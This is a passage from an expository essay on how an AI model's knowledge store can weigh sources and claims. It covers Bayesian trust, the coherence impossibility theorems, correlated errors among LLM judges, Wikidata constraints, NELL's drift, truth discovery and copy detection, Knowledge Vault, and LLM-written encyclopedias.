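The alternative is to use track records, which this literature calls outcome-based updating. Suppose a visit to Tallinn later confirms the move reported by the honest contact, in whom the assistant's trust had fallen to 0.23. Setting *h* to 1 in Bovens and Hartmann's formula gives trust of 0.75, which is higher than before the report.

If the assistant is certain that a report is true (*P* = 1), Olsson's formula changes the trust curve exactly as the Beta formula does when it counts one more correct report. If the assistant is certain that the report is false, the change is the same as for one more wrong report. Otherwise, the formula counts the report as partly right and partly wrong, in proportion to how strongly the assistant believes the claim after hearing it. Expectation-based updating therefore keeps a track record that uses the assistant's own beliefs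 in place of the missing outcomes.

Outcomes also need interpretation. A parcel may come back from Riga because the plant has moved or because someone printed the wrong label. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that an outcome-based estimate assumes perfect knowledge of the outcome, which raises the question of how to justify that confidence. They still see a practical difference between a test whose accuracy nobody knows and a result that people can know by ordinary standards. Merdes and colleagues observe that people who use a medical test don't expect to learn its accuracy from their own use, because the test went through extensive testing before it reached the market. A store could likewise try out a source on questions with known answers before relying on it for open ones.

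The formulas for the claim are still useful when trust in the source is based on outcomes. The logistics desk's record gives it an estimated reliability of 0.94. Suppose this means that it reports a move in 94% of cases where one has happened and 6% of cases where none has. If the assistant was 90% sure of Riga, the desk's notice raises the probability of the move from 0.10 to 0.64. A rule based only on the record would treat the notice as 94% likely to be true and admit it, but at 0.64 the assistant should ask for confirmation before booking freight.

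In an experiment with agent memory, the performance of Bayesian updating depended on the reliability information it received. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), it scored 67.1 when it treated all claims as equally reliable, below the 73.5 of a memory that kept only the latest claim. When it received reliability values that reflected the sources' true trustworthiness, it scored 100, against 74.3 for keeping the latest claim. It failed when the signal was inverted, so that the more confident claims were the wrong ones.

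Bayesian calculations can also supply the correct answers for training language models. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated sets of reports on yes-or-no questions. Each set included the sources' past records and noted which reports repeated earlier ones. They calculated trust from the records with the Beta formula and counted each original observation once. They trained two small models to leave their estimate unchanged after a copy and to revise it by the correct amount after a new observation.

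Compared with models trained only on the correct probability for each set of reports, these models made errors 41–44% smaller when new evidence arrived, and their estimates drifted about 90% less over eight rounds of copying. The models with ordinary training responded to the difference between a copy and a new observation only 3–7% as strongly as they should have, compared with about 77% after the new training. But Huang and colleagues told the models which reports were copies, whereas an assistant with a full inbox has to identify the copies itself.

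## Whether coherence is a sign of truth

When several messages agree, an assistant may be inclined to believe them even if it can't tell whether they were copied from one another. Supporters of a coherence test and supporters of a source test disagree first about how strongly such agreement supports a claim, a question that probability theory partly answers.

### Agreement between worthless witnesses

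In 1997 Michael Huemer proved that when two independent witnesses say the same thing, their agreement supports their claim only if their reports have some credibility of their own, as Lewis held and BonJour denied. The proof uses the ratio of the chance of hearing a report if the claim is true to the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the report by this ratio gives its odds after the report.

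1. Suppose each report is worthless alone, so that hearing it leaves the claim's probability unchanged. Its ratio must then be 1. The witness is as likely to say "Tallinn" when the plant is not there as when it is.
2. Suppose the reports are also independent, given the truth of the matter. The chance of hearing both is then the product of the two separate chances, whether the claim is true or false, so the ratios multiply.
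3. The ratio for the two reports together is 1 × 1 = 1, and the probability of the claim still does not change.

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, gives the example of two witnesses who each flip a coin to decide what to report. If both coins land heads, the witnesses agree, but nobody has learned anything about the event. Adding more such witnesses makes no difference, because each report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so leaves the odds unchanged.

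Reports that are only slightly credible are enough to change the result. Suppose the assistant gives the move to Tallinn a probability of 30%, and each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Ten agreeing reports raise the probability to 53%, and 50 raise it to 98%. Coherence can therefore raise the probability of a claim only if the reports already have some credibility of their own.

A witness's report can seem worthless when it isn't, which makes BonJour's view tempting. Suppose the plant could be in any of 50 towns, and each stranger the assistant asks has a 10% chance of knowing which and otherwise picks a town at random. A stranger who says "Tallinn" is probably guessing, yet the report raises the probability that the plant is there from 2% to 12%. A second matching report raises it to 47%, and a third to 85%. The agreement is evidence only because each stranger might have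 known the answer, which is also why the first report had some value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a reading on which BonJour meant only that a single report leaves the claim no more likely than not. A report that raises a claim's probability from 2% to 50% would fit that description, but few people would call it worthless.

Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) extended the proof to witnesses who say different things. Helen says that Robert has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Each claim makes the other more likely. But if neither report alone makes its own claim more likely, and the reports are independent, hearing both does not change the probability that both claims are true. The result therefore also applies to a knowledge store, where most claims that support one another differ in content.

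### Two measures of coherence

Most real sources have some credibility, so the more practical question is whether a more coherent set of claims is then more likely to be true. Answering it requires a measure of coherence. Two simple ones, for claims *A* and *B*, are

overlap = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A* or *B*)

Shogenji's measure = P(*A* and *B*) / [P(*A*) × P(*B*)].

The overlap measure ranges from 0, when the claims exclude each other, to 1, when they are always true or false together. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, published in 1999, divides how often the claims are true together by how often they would be if they were unrelated. A value of 1 on this measure means the claims are unrelated, and there is no upper limit.

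Suppose the firm has 100 suppliers. In the past year, 10 of them ended a lease, 8 changed the address on their invoices, and 6 did both, so 12 did at least one. The overlap is 6/12, or 0.5, and Shogenji's measure is 0.06 / (0.10 × 0.08), or 7.5. Two other facts are more common. Sixty suppliers have a warehouse in Riga, 50 deliver within two days, and both are true of 40. The overlap for this pair is slightly higher, at 40/70, or 0.57, but Shogenji's measure is only 1.3. The two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how much claims agree, while Shogenji's measure captures how striking their agreement is.

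The overlap measure would make a poor admission test because adding a claim can never raise it. Each new claim can only reduce the chance that all the claims are true and increase the chance that at least one is. Lewis's own definition, which asks whether each claim becomes more probable given all the others, has a different fault. Olsson imagines four claims about a murder suspect: that the suspect is a student, likes parties, is an octogenarian and watches birds. In this town, all the students and only the students like parties, and all the octogenarians and only the octogenarians watch birds. Each claim is certain given the other three, though hardly anyone fits all four. A store could likewise hold two stories that are unlikely to both be true, and a program that checked each claim against the rest would pass every one.

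### The penguin case

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly, which fits badly with Jane's claim. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both could be true. The set is now more coherent, but all three claims can't be more likely to be true together than the first two are.

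Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo. Of these, 100 are birds, 900 cannot fly, and only two are birds that cannot fly, one of them a penguin. Adding the claim that Tweety is a penguin to the claims that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly raises Shogenji's measure of coherence from 0.02 to 11, but halves the probability that all the claims are true, from 0.2% to 0.1%.

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this calculation leaves out the reports. Rick's statement is evidence too, so the fair comparison is between two claims given two reports and three claims given three reports. If Jane, Carl and Rick are each right 90% of the time and report independently, the first two claims have a 1.8% chance of both being true after two reports. After Rick's report, there is a 7.5% chance that all three claims are true, so the larger set is more probable as well as more coherent.

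The reply works only if a source, like Rick, has reported the added claim. Suppose the assistant finds addresses for a supplier in both Riga and Tallinn, and resolves the conflict by adding to its store that the supplier has two plants. No source has reported a second plant. The new claim makes the store more coherent, but Klein and Warfield's arithmetic still applies, so the enlarged set of claims is less likely to be true than the original set.

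### The impossibility theorems

The exchange led philosophers to ask whether the more coherent of two sets of claims is always at least as likely to be true, if all the claims come from independent sources with the same, imperfect reliability. Two theorems show that no measure of coherence based only on the claims' contents can guarantee this.

Bovens and Hartmann proved their impossibility result in their 2003 book. They compare two sets of three claims. Before any reports arrive, both sets have the same probability that all three claims are true, but they differ in how many claims are likely to be false if not all are true. The numbers below use the same setup.

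| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 90% |
| All three false | 70% | 0% |
| Overlap measure | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Shogenji's measure | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Chance that all are true, if each source is right two-thirds of the time | 35% | 31% |
| Chance that all are true, if each source is right 90% of the time | 81% | 90% |

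The claims in the first set tend to be true or false together, so both measures rate it as more coherent. It is also more likely to be true if the sources are poor, but the second set is more likely to be true if they are good. With good sources, the main danger is a single mistake. One mistake is enough for the sources to report all three claims in the first set when only two are true, whereas wrongly reporting the whole second set takes two mistakes.

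This gives a way to refute any measure. A measure that rates the first set as more coherent fails when the sources are right 90% of the time, and one that rates the second set higher fails when they are right two-thirds of the time. A measure that rates the sets as equally coherent also fails, because Bovens and Hartmann require equally coherent sets to be equally probable.

Olsson's theorem, from his 2005 book *Against Coherence*, requires only two witnesses who say the same thing. Suppose two contacts are asked which town a plant is in, and both name Tallinn. In the first case there are ten equally likely towns, and in the second there are two. A reliable contact knows the answer, and an unreliable one picks a town at random. Shogenji's measure of coherence is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

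If each contact has a 50% chance of being reliable, the probability of Tallinn is 93% with ten towns and 90% with two. If each has only a 20% chance, the figures are 58% and 69%. With ten towns, the contacts are less likely to agree by chance, but Tallinn was also less likely to begin with. Which effect is stronger depends on how reliable the contacts are. Olsson again picks the reliability that makes the measure wrong, which works against every measure that gives the two cases different scores.

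This construction does not affect the overlap measure, because that measure gives every case of complete agreement a score of 1, but the measure fails in simpler cases. In Olsson's example, one group is two people who both say that a die landed on one. The other is a crowd of 100, of whom 99 say one and the last says "one or two". The crowd is more convincing, even though its overlap is only half as large.

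Coherence can still be useful despite both theorems. Each shows that some comparisons based on coherence are wrong, so a store needs information about source reliability, as well as a coherence score, to determine the probability of a set of claims.

### Replies to the theorems

Huemer has since withdrawn his 1997 argument, first in *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007) and then in a 2011 paper that he summarizes in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. He now thinks the usual definition of independence is too strict. It is meant to rule out witnesses who copy each other, and a weaker condition can do that. Under this condition, once the first witness has made a claim, the second should be more likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false.

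Two reports that agree can then be worth more together than separately. Suppose each of two contacts has a 50% chance of reporting a move, whether or not it has happened, so one contact's answer alone is worthless. Their answers match 80% of the time if the plant has moved and 50% of the time if it hasn't. If the probability of a move was 50% beforehand, it rises to 62% when both contacts report one, but it also rises to 62% when both deny it. Huemer noticed this odd consequence and avoids it by redefining a worthless report as one that changes nothing if the other witness fails to confirm it. But if confirmed reports raise the probability and unconfirmed ones leave it unchanged, a first report already raises it a little before the second witness has spoken. This looks very much like the initial credibility that Lewis asked for. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

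Huemer's objections to the impossibility theorems are stronger. One is that coherence may not depend on content alone. Two people who independently say "Tallinn" support that answer better than one person who says it twice, even though the content is the same. An assistant that accepts this has to know who sent each message before it can measure coherence.

He also questions what it means to keep other things equal. In the table above, each claim's chance of being true before any reports arrive is 23% in the first set and 40% in the second. If a fair comparison has to match these figures too, the proof no longer works. But when they match, a higher score on Shogenji's measure only means that the claims were more likely to be true together before any reports arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding such conditions may make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

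Poston argues that the problem is the probabilistic framework, which Paul Thagard also considers unsuitable for coherence. Poston applies Thagard's method, which accepts the claims that satisfy the most constraints. With a single witness of unknown reliability, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain the report equally well. When two witnesses agree and have had no observed contact, the best explanation is that both are independent and truthful. On this account, agreement gives the reports credibility that neither had alone.

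However, the rival explanation, that both witnesses are misleading and have colluded, scores 11 by the same count, a difference of only one point. The two explanations would tie without the evidence that the witnesses had no contact, and an assistant reading its inbox rarely has evidence about who has been talking to whom.

Other philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. In *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, Angere (2007) argued that coherence can be a fallible indication of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his computer simulations found that, for almost all established measures, higher coherence usually comes with higher probability. But in *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008), he found that when someone knows very little, the measures work about equally well, and no better than using the claims'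 probability before the reports came in.

Roche proves in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* that if all you know about a person's beliefs is that they are coherent, any given one of them is more likely to be true than if you knew nothing about them. In one of his examples, learning that the beliefs are coherent raises the probability from 28% to 50%, but learning only that they are consistent raises it just as much. In a second example, consistency raises it almost as much as coherence. Roche concludes that coherentists should not take much comfort from his result, partly because a belief in a coherent set may still be no more likely to be true than false.

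Incoherence is easier to use than coherence. If two claims cannot both be true, at least one is false, no matter how good their sources are. No conclusion this certain follows from agreement. Olsson accepts this negative role for coherence, holding that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs. However, incoherence does not show which claim is wrong, and checking for it does not detect false claims that fit together.

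### False claims that support one another

From about 2012 to 2022, the Chinese Wikipedia contributor Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on medieval Russian history, much of it invented. One described a great silver mine at Kashin in detail, including its soil and refining process. In 2022 a Chinese novelist, Yifan, came across the article while researching a book and asked Russian speakers to check the references. Some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. Zhemao later apologized and admitted piecing together foreign texts with translation software and filling the gaps with imagination. Zhemao also explained that one lie had required others to support it.

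That last remark describes how a coherent false cluster grows. Each invented event needs people, places and causes, and supplying them makes the whole more coherent as well as more false. A reader who doubted one article could find apparent support for it in the others, although Zhemao had invented all 200. A test of fit would have kept approving new articles, since each matched the earlier ones.

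Checking the references exposed Zhemao, but this method can fail too. In February 2009, shortly before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous prankster added "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names on German Wikipedia. The tabloid *Bild* and the news site *Spiegel Online*, among others, printed the false name. When Wikipedia's editors asked for evidence of the name, someone cited *Spiegel Online*, which had only repeated the error.

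This is circular citation, in which a claim comes back to its starting point with what looks like outside confirmation. The reference was real, the article contained the name, and the publisher had a good reputation. One more first name also fitted well with a nobleman who already had so many. The claim would therefore have passed checks for faithfulness, the publisher's record and fit. Only the history of how the name reached *Spiegel Online* could have revealed the problem, and news articles seldom include that. Attackers can create the same pattern on purpose.

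Goldman's 2001 paper on experts explains why copies add no evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, they are as likely to repeat the guru's mistakes as the guru's truths. Once we know the guru's opinion, the ratio for a follower's agreement is 1, as it was for the worthless witnesses, so even a thousand such followers add no evidence.

Followers who do some checking add a little evidence. Suppose the guru's word has made a claim 80% likely. If a follower always repeats the guru's truths but also passes on 80% of the guru's mistakes, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which raises the probability to 83%. An assistant should therefore ask whether each new source would have caught the error if the earlier sources had been wrong.

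### The effective number of reports

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much dependence costs. It treats each source's mistakes as a series of errors on many questions and uses the average correlation *r* between the errors of two sources. A correlation of 0 means that knowing when one source errs does not help predict when another does, and 1 means that they always err together. If *n* sources have equally variable errors, the effective number of independent reports is

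effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Averaging many reports cancels out errors that go in different directions but leaves shared errors in place. The formula gives the number of independent reports whose average would be as precise as the average of the actual reports.

| Correlation between errors | What 10 reports count for | Limit for any number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none |
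| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports count for fewer than two, and a million would never count for more than two.

Language models' errors are correlated to about this degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 such questions, each labelled by 100 people, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By the formula, the nine models provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes.

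All nine models agreed on 319 of the questions and were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers. Across all the questions, the majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. Some of the errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli took the most popular human answer as correct. But the effective numbers of independent judges were similar on two similar tasks and on a test of choosing the better of two replies.

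Attempts to make the panel more varied did not help much. Models from the same developer made only slightly more similar errors than models from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy barely improved the result. Track records can be used to identify good judges, but not to make their errors independent.

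Newer and more accurate models can be even less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of replies to the same prompt. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right far more often, about 92% of the time on average. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The experiment does not show why their errors were more correlated.

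The effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel contains, not how often the panel is right. Adding weaker models to six frontier models roughly doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two kinds of model made different mistakes. The combined panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while the three frontier models, with 1.4 effective votes, were right on 93.3%. On a second set of questions, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate. An assistant should therefore not reject a good source because it resembles another good source, but it should avoid counting their agreement twice.

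An average correlation can also obscure a small group of sources that make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that when shared errors are concentrated in a few judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. A cluster of false claims can be missed in the same way. For example, ten suppliers' websites may be independent on most subjects but have copied one wrong address from the same directory.

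Using the formula requires knowing when the sources were wrong, since two sources may agree on a true claim simply because both are right. Identifying their errors takes questions with known answers, which are also needed to establish a track record. Shared mistakes also suggest copying, and programs that compare databases check for them.

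## How knowledge graphs check facts and sources

Deciding which claims to admit is a far larger task for knowledge graphs than for any office assistant. Because every fact in a graph has the same three parts (a subject, a relation and a value), a program can test millions of these triples against one rule. Wikidata, a public graph that anyone can edit, held about 1.15 billion statements in December 2020, according to *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021). Tens of thousands of people and automated programs had contributed them.

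### Wikidata's rules

Wikidata checks coherence with property constraints, which are rules about how editors should use each relation. For example, a person should have only one place of birth and should not die before being born. Some constraints restrict types, so that only a person or something similar should have an occupation. Others require a matching statement, so if Anna's entry lists Ben as her spouse, Ben's should list Anna. Wikidata admits statements that break these rules and leaves editors to deal with the resulting warnings. *Wikidata on MARS* (2020) explains that constraints add nothing to what Wikidata states and only signal that something is questionable.

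Shenoy and colleagues tested five of the 30 kinds of constraint on data up to January 2021. Only 0.08% of the statements under mandatory type rules broke them. They also collected 76.5 million statements that editors had removed since 2014 and not restored. Of those under a mandatory type rule, 33% had broken it, so breaking a rule was a strong warning sign, but the other two-thirds had passed. Under the ordinary type rules, which cover about ten times as many statements, 85% of removed statements had passed. Removal is only a rough sign of falsehood, since editors also remove statements when they merge duplicate entries or tidy spellings.

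A false statement easily passes constraint checks if it has the right form. If Wikidata listed Riga as the birthplace of someone born in Tallinn, the entry would still have a single birthplace that is a city. The people Zhemao invented could also have passed, as long as their dates were in chronological order.

A warning also doesn't show what is wrong. If Anna's entry lists Ben but Ben's doesn't list Anna, either Ben's entry is missing a statement or Anna's contains a false one. Sometimes the rule is out of date. Editors had designed the relation "towards" for transport stops, and all 64 statements that used it broke its type rule. But 28 of them sensibly used it to give the direction of blood flow in veins, and a store that refused every statement that broke a rule would have lost them.

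In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) looked for things that Wikidata places in two classes that cannot overlap. They found many incorrect statements and contradictions, and they wrote queries to trace each conflict to the "culprit" behind it.

### How NELL's mistakes spread

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, used what it had already stored to find new facts. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) gave the program 10 to 15 examples for each of 123 categories, such as cities, and 55 relations, such as which company makes which product. NELL looked for phrases that appeared with the examples, such as "mayor of X", used those phrases to find new examples, and then learned more phrases from those examples.

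NELL promoted a candidate to a belief when one of its components was more than 90% confident, or when several less confident components proposed it. It never withdrew a belief after promoting it. The component that read ordinary text gave a candidate found by *c* phrases a confidence of 1 − 0.5^*c*, so four phrases were enough for promotion. That formula would make sense if the phrases erred independently, but NELL had learned them from the same beliefs. If it wrongly filed browser cookies under baked goods, it might then learn the phrase "delete your X" and conclude that emails and photos were baked goods too.

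In 67 days, NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run and found that 90% were correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. On these figures, NELL promoted about half of its false beliefs in the last third.

This happened even though NELL had safeguards. It could not add a name to the category of cities if it had already classified the name as a person's, and both items in a relation had to be of the right type. The team calls this coupling, because what the program accepts in one category limits what it can accept in another. Mitchell (2010), a member of the team, reported a shorter test of ten rounds. Without coupling, 41% of the category members found from text were correct, as were 59% of those found from the formatting of web pages. With coupling, 90% were correct. For relations, the figures without coupling were 69%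 from text and 91% from formatting, compared with 95% with coupling.

Coupling slowed the drift but did not stop it, because a false belief of the right type still passes, and the program can learn bad phrases from it. Carlson and colleagues planned to let a person correct NELL for 10–15 minutes a day, but they used little human help in this run.

### Who rates Wikipedia's sources

A Wikidata editor can attach a reference to a statement, which lets others check whether the statement matches the source, but not whether the source is reliable. Wikipedia's editors also rate sources for reliability.

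Wikipedia's Perennial Sources list rates sources whose reliability is often discussed. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, count 880 web domains on it, with ratings such as "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". Volunteers settle the ratings in public discussions, using a guideline whose criteria include a publisher's reputation for checking facts.

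Wikipedia's editors rate a source by discussing it in public, without counting its correct and incorrect claims. They can therefore rate a source before anyone has checked its claims against outcomes, but the rating may reflect opinions the editors share. Elon Musk has attacked Wikipedia as an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Critics can at least read the discussions to see the reasons for a rating and argue against them.

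The list leaves most websites unrated, and editors do not enforce it strictly. In the Wikipedia articles that Triedman and Mantzarlis studied, 12.7% of citations went to generally reliable domains, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. More than a fifth of the articles cited at least one generally unreliable source.

### Truth discovery

Truth discovery programs estimate how reliable sources are without human editors. A program first gives every source the same reliability score. It then scores each claim by the reliability of the sources that make it, rescores each source by the scores of its claims, and repeats these two steps.

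| Question | Carrier's site | Business directory | Trade newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which town is the plant in? | Tallinn | Tallinn | Riga |
| When does the dock close? | 15:00 | 17:00 | 15:00 |
| Who manages the plant? | Kask | Tamm | Ozols |

The calculation below uses the basic model described by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. It assumes that each question has one correct answer and *n* equally likely wrong ones, and that sources make mistakes independently. Every possible answer starts with a weight of 1. A source with accuracy *A* multiplies the weight of each answer it gives by

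*nA* / (1 − *A*).

An answer's score is its share of the total weight of all possible answers to the question. A source's new accuracy is the average score of its answers.

With *n* = 10 and a starting accuracy of 0.8, each source multiplies the weight of the answer it gives by 40. Tallinn has two sources and a weight of 1,600, Riga has a weight of 40, and the nine other possible towns each have a weight of 1. Tallinn therefore scores 1,600/1,649, or 0.97.

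| Round | Score of Tallinn and of 15:00 | Score of Kask | New trust in the carrier | New trust in each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

The three managers tie in the first round. But the carrier agreed with the majority on the other two questions, so the program ends up accepting the carrier's answer to the third, which no other source gives. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, but 95% confidence is far too high when it rests on only two agreements. Like the Bayesian trust models, the program treats agreement with the claims it currently accepts as a sign of accuracy.

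### How copies win, and how to find them

Websites often copy one another. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues describe two false reports that spread across several sources: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a claim that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

If the carrier's three answers are correct but two more sites copy everything in the newsletter, Riga gets three votes to Tallinn's two. After one round, trust in the newsletter and its copies rises to 0.99, while trust in the carrier falls to 0.34 and trust in the directory to 0.01. Further rounds make the mistake harder to correct, because the sources that were right about the town have lost most of their influence.

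Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a way to detect copying from the answers alone. Two good sources will often give the same correct answer, because there is only one. They will rarely make the same mistake independently, because there are many possible mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that an independent answer is wrong, *n* the number of possible wrong answers and *c* the share of its answers that a copier copies. Each question that two sources both answer changes the odds that one depends on the other:

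- A shared correct answer multiplies the odds by 1 − *c* + *c*/(1 − *e*).
- A shared mistake multiplies them by 1 − *c* + *cn*/*e*.
- Different answers multiply them by 1 − *c*.

If *e* is 0.2, *n* is 10 and *c* is 0.8, a shared correct answer multiplies the odds by 1.2, a shared mistake by 40.2 and a disagreement by 0.2. Suppose the program starts by giving each pair of sites a 20% chance of being connected. The newsletter and one of its copies share one correct answer and two mistakes, which raises the chance to 99.8%. The carrier and the directory share one correct answer and disagree twice, which lowers it to 1.2%.

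The program then counts each copier's vote as 0.2, the chance that the site's answer is independent. Riga's total falls from three votes to 1.4, and Tallinn wins with two. Ozols still leads Kask by 1.4 votes to one, until the program also gives the carrier more weight because it was right about the town and the dock. Dong and colleagues describe a similar case, in which five sources report where five researchers work. Simple voting gets three of the researchers wrong. Ignoring the copies corrects two, and weighting the sources by accuracy corrects the third.

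However, the program can't find the copies without identifying which answers are mistakes, and vice versa. It alternates between the two tasks, which can produce wrong results if its starting assumptions are wrong. If it has already accepted Riga and Ozols because the three matching sites give them, it counts the sites' shared answers as correct and calculates only a 30% chance of copying. It would need about 20 identical answers to reach 90%, but two independent sites could also give 20 identical answers if they were more accurate than the program assumed. Li and colleagues warn that such methods need many sources and can mistake agreement between accurate sources for copying.

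### When non-experts are enough

Truth discovery gives probabilities, but in *Truth-Tracking with Non-Expert Information Sources*, Singleton and Booth (2022) used logic to work out when a learner is certain to find the truth eventually.

In their example, a doctor can tell whether a patient has at least one of two conditions, but not which. A technician can test only for the first. If a patient has only the second, the doctor finds that at least one is present and the technician rules out the first, so together they can diagnose the second. If a patient has both, the technician confirms the first, but they can't tell whether the patient also has the second.

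Singleton and Booth prove that a learner can settle a question exactly when the sources, between them, have expertise on true statements that together imply the answer. A wide spread of expertise therefore helps, even if no source is an expert on everything. Finding out how much a source knows is easier when it knows little. A learner would need to see a source's reports on at least 1,023 different cases to establish that the source can judge every combination of ten yes-or-no facts. The learner must also go beyond deduction and assume that sources can rule a possibility out until their reports show otherwise.

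These guarantees require every source to eventually report everything it considers possible and nothing it could rule out. A source that lies breaks this condition, and so does a newsletter that names only Riga when its writers are unsure of the town.

### Google's attempt to score the web

In 2014, Google researchers described Knowledge Vault, a system that tried to estimate whether claims across the web were true. It used 16 programs to extract triples from web pages and combined their results with expectations learned from Freebase, an existing knowledge graph. One such expectation is that two people who have a child together are more likely to be married.

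In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong and colleagues used 2.8 billion of the extracted triples, from more than two billion pages, to estimate how trustworthy websites were. The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the websites did, and a method that attributed these mistakes to the websites would underrate good sources, so the team estimated the two kinds of error separately. In their example, five programs read eight pages and extract Barack Obama's nationality as "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. Only two of the pages give Kenya, and two error-prone programs make most of the extraction errors.

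The programs had extracted only one triple from each of more than a billion pages, too little to judge a page by. The method could therefore pool pages from the same website, much as a store could combine a reporter's record with the newspaper's. The team had enough data to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

The team checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 to be trustworthy. None of the other 15 failed because its facts were wrong. Most had scored highly because of trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site listing each film's language as Hindi. The scores also had little to do with popularity. All 15 celebrity gossip sites the team examined scored in the bottom half for trust, though 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, which measures a page's importance by the links to it.

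The results depended heavily on the accuracy assigned to each website at the start. The program scored 0.44 out of 1 at ranking true triples above false ones when every website started at 0.8, and 0.69 when each website's starting accuracy came from its agreement with Freebase. But Freebase also supplied much of the answer key. The test counted a triple as false if Freebase lacked it and gave a different value. A website that correctly reported a change before Freebase recorded it would therefore have lost trust. The method also ignored copying between websites, because nobody had found a way to detect it across billions of pages.

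### Encyclopedias written by language models

A language model can now fill a knowledge graph from its own memory. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) describe an earlier project, GPTKB, that extracted 101 million triples about 2.9 million things this way. They extended the idea to encyclopedia articles. Three models started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and wrote about 1.3 million articles without looking anything up, mostly by following links in their own earlier articles.

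Another model then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia. It searched for evidence using only the article's subject, so the article's claims could not influence what it found. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The checking model made mistakes. A person who reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, found 24 contradictions, compared with the model's 33.

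A store that refused only contradicted claims would have admitted nearly 99% of these claims, while one that required support would have refused almost a third. Choosing between the rules requires knowing how many of the unsettled claims, those neither supported nor contradicted, are true. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims in an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left the other six unsettled. Other vetted websites supported five of those six.

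The companion paper *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) found that support fell from 94% for articles one link away from the starting point to 56% for articles six links away. The share of contradicted claims never rose above 2%, but the unsettled share grew from 4% to 43%. This looks like NELL's decline, but the cause may be different, because Wikipedia has less information about obscure subjects. False claims about those subjects would also be the hardest to catch.

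Grokipedia, which Musk launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, uses xAI's language model Grok to write articles and choose their sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared nearly all of the 885,279 articles it launched with to Wikipedia. Of these, 56% carried a notice that xAI had adapted the text from Wikipedia, and some of the others also contained copied passages. One, about an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Copy detection uses shared mistakes like this as evidence of copying. Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations went to Wikipedia or its sister sites, so an assistant that relied on citations to trace copying would have missed almost all of it.

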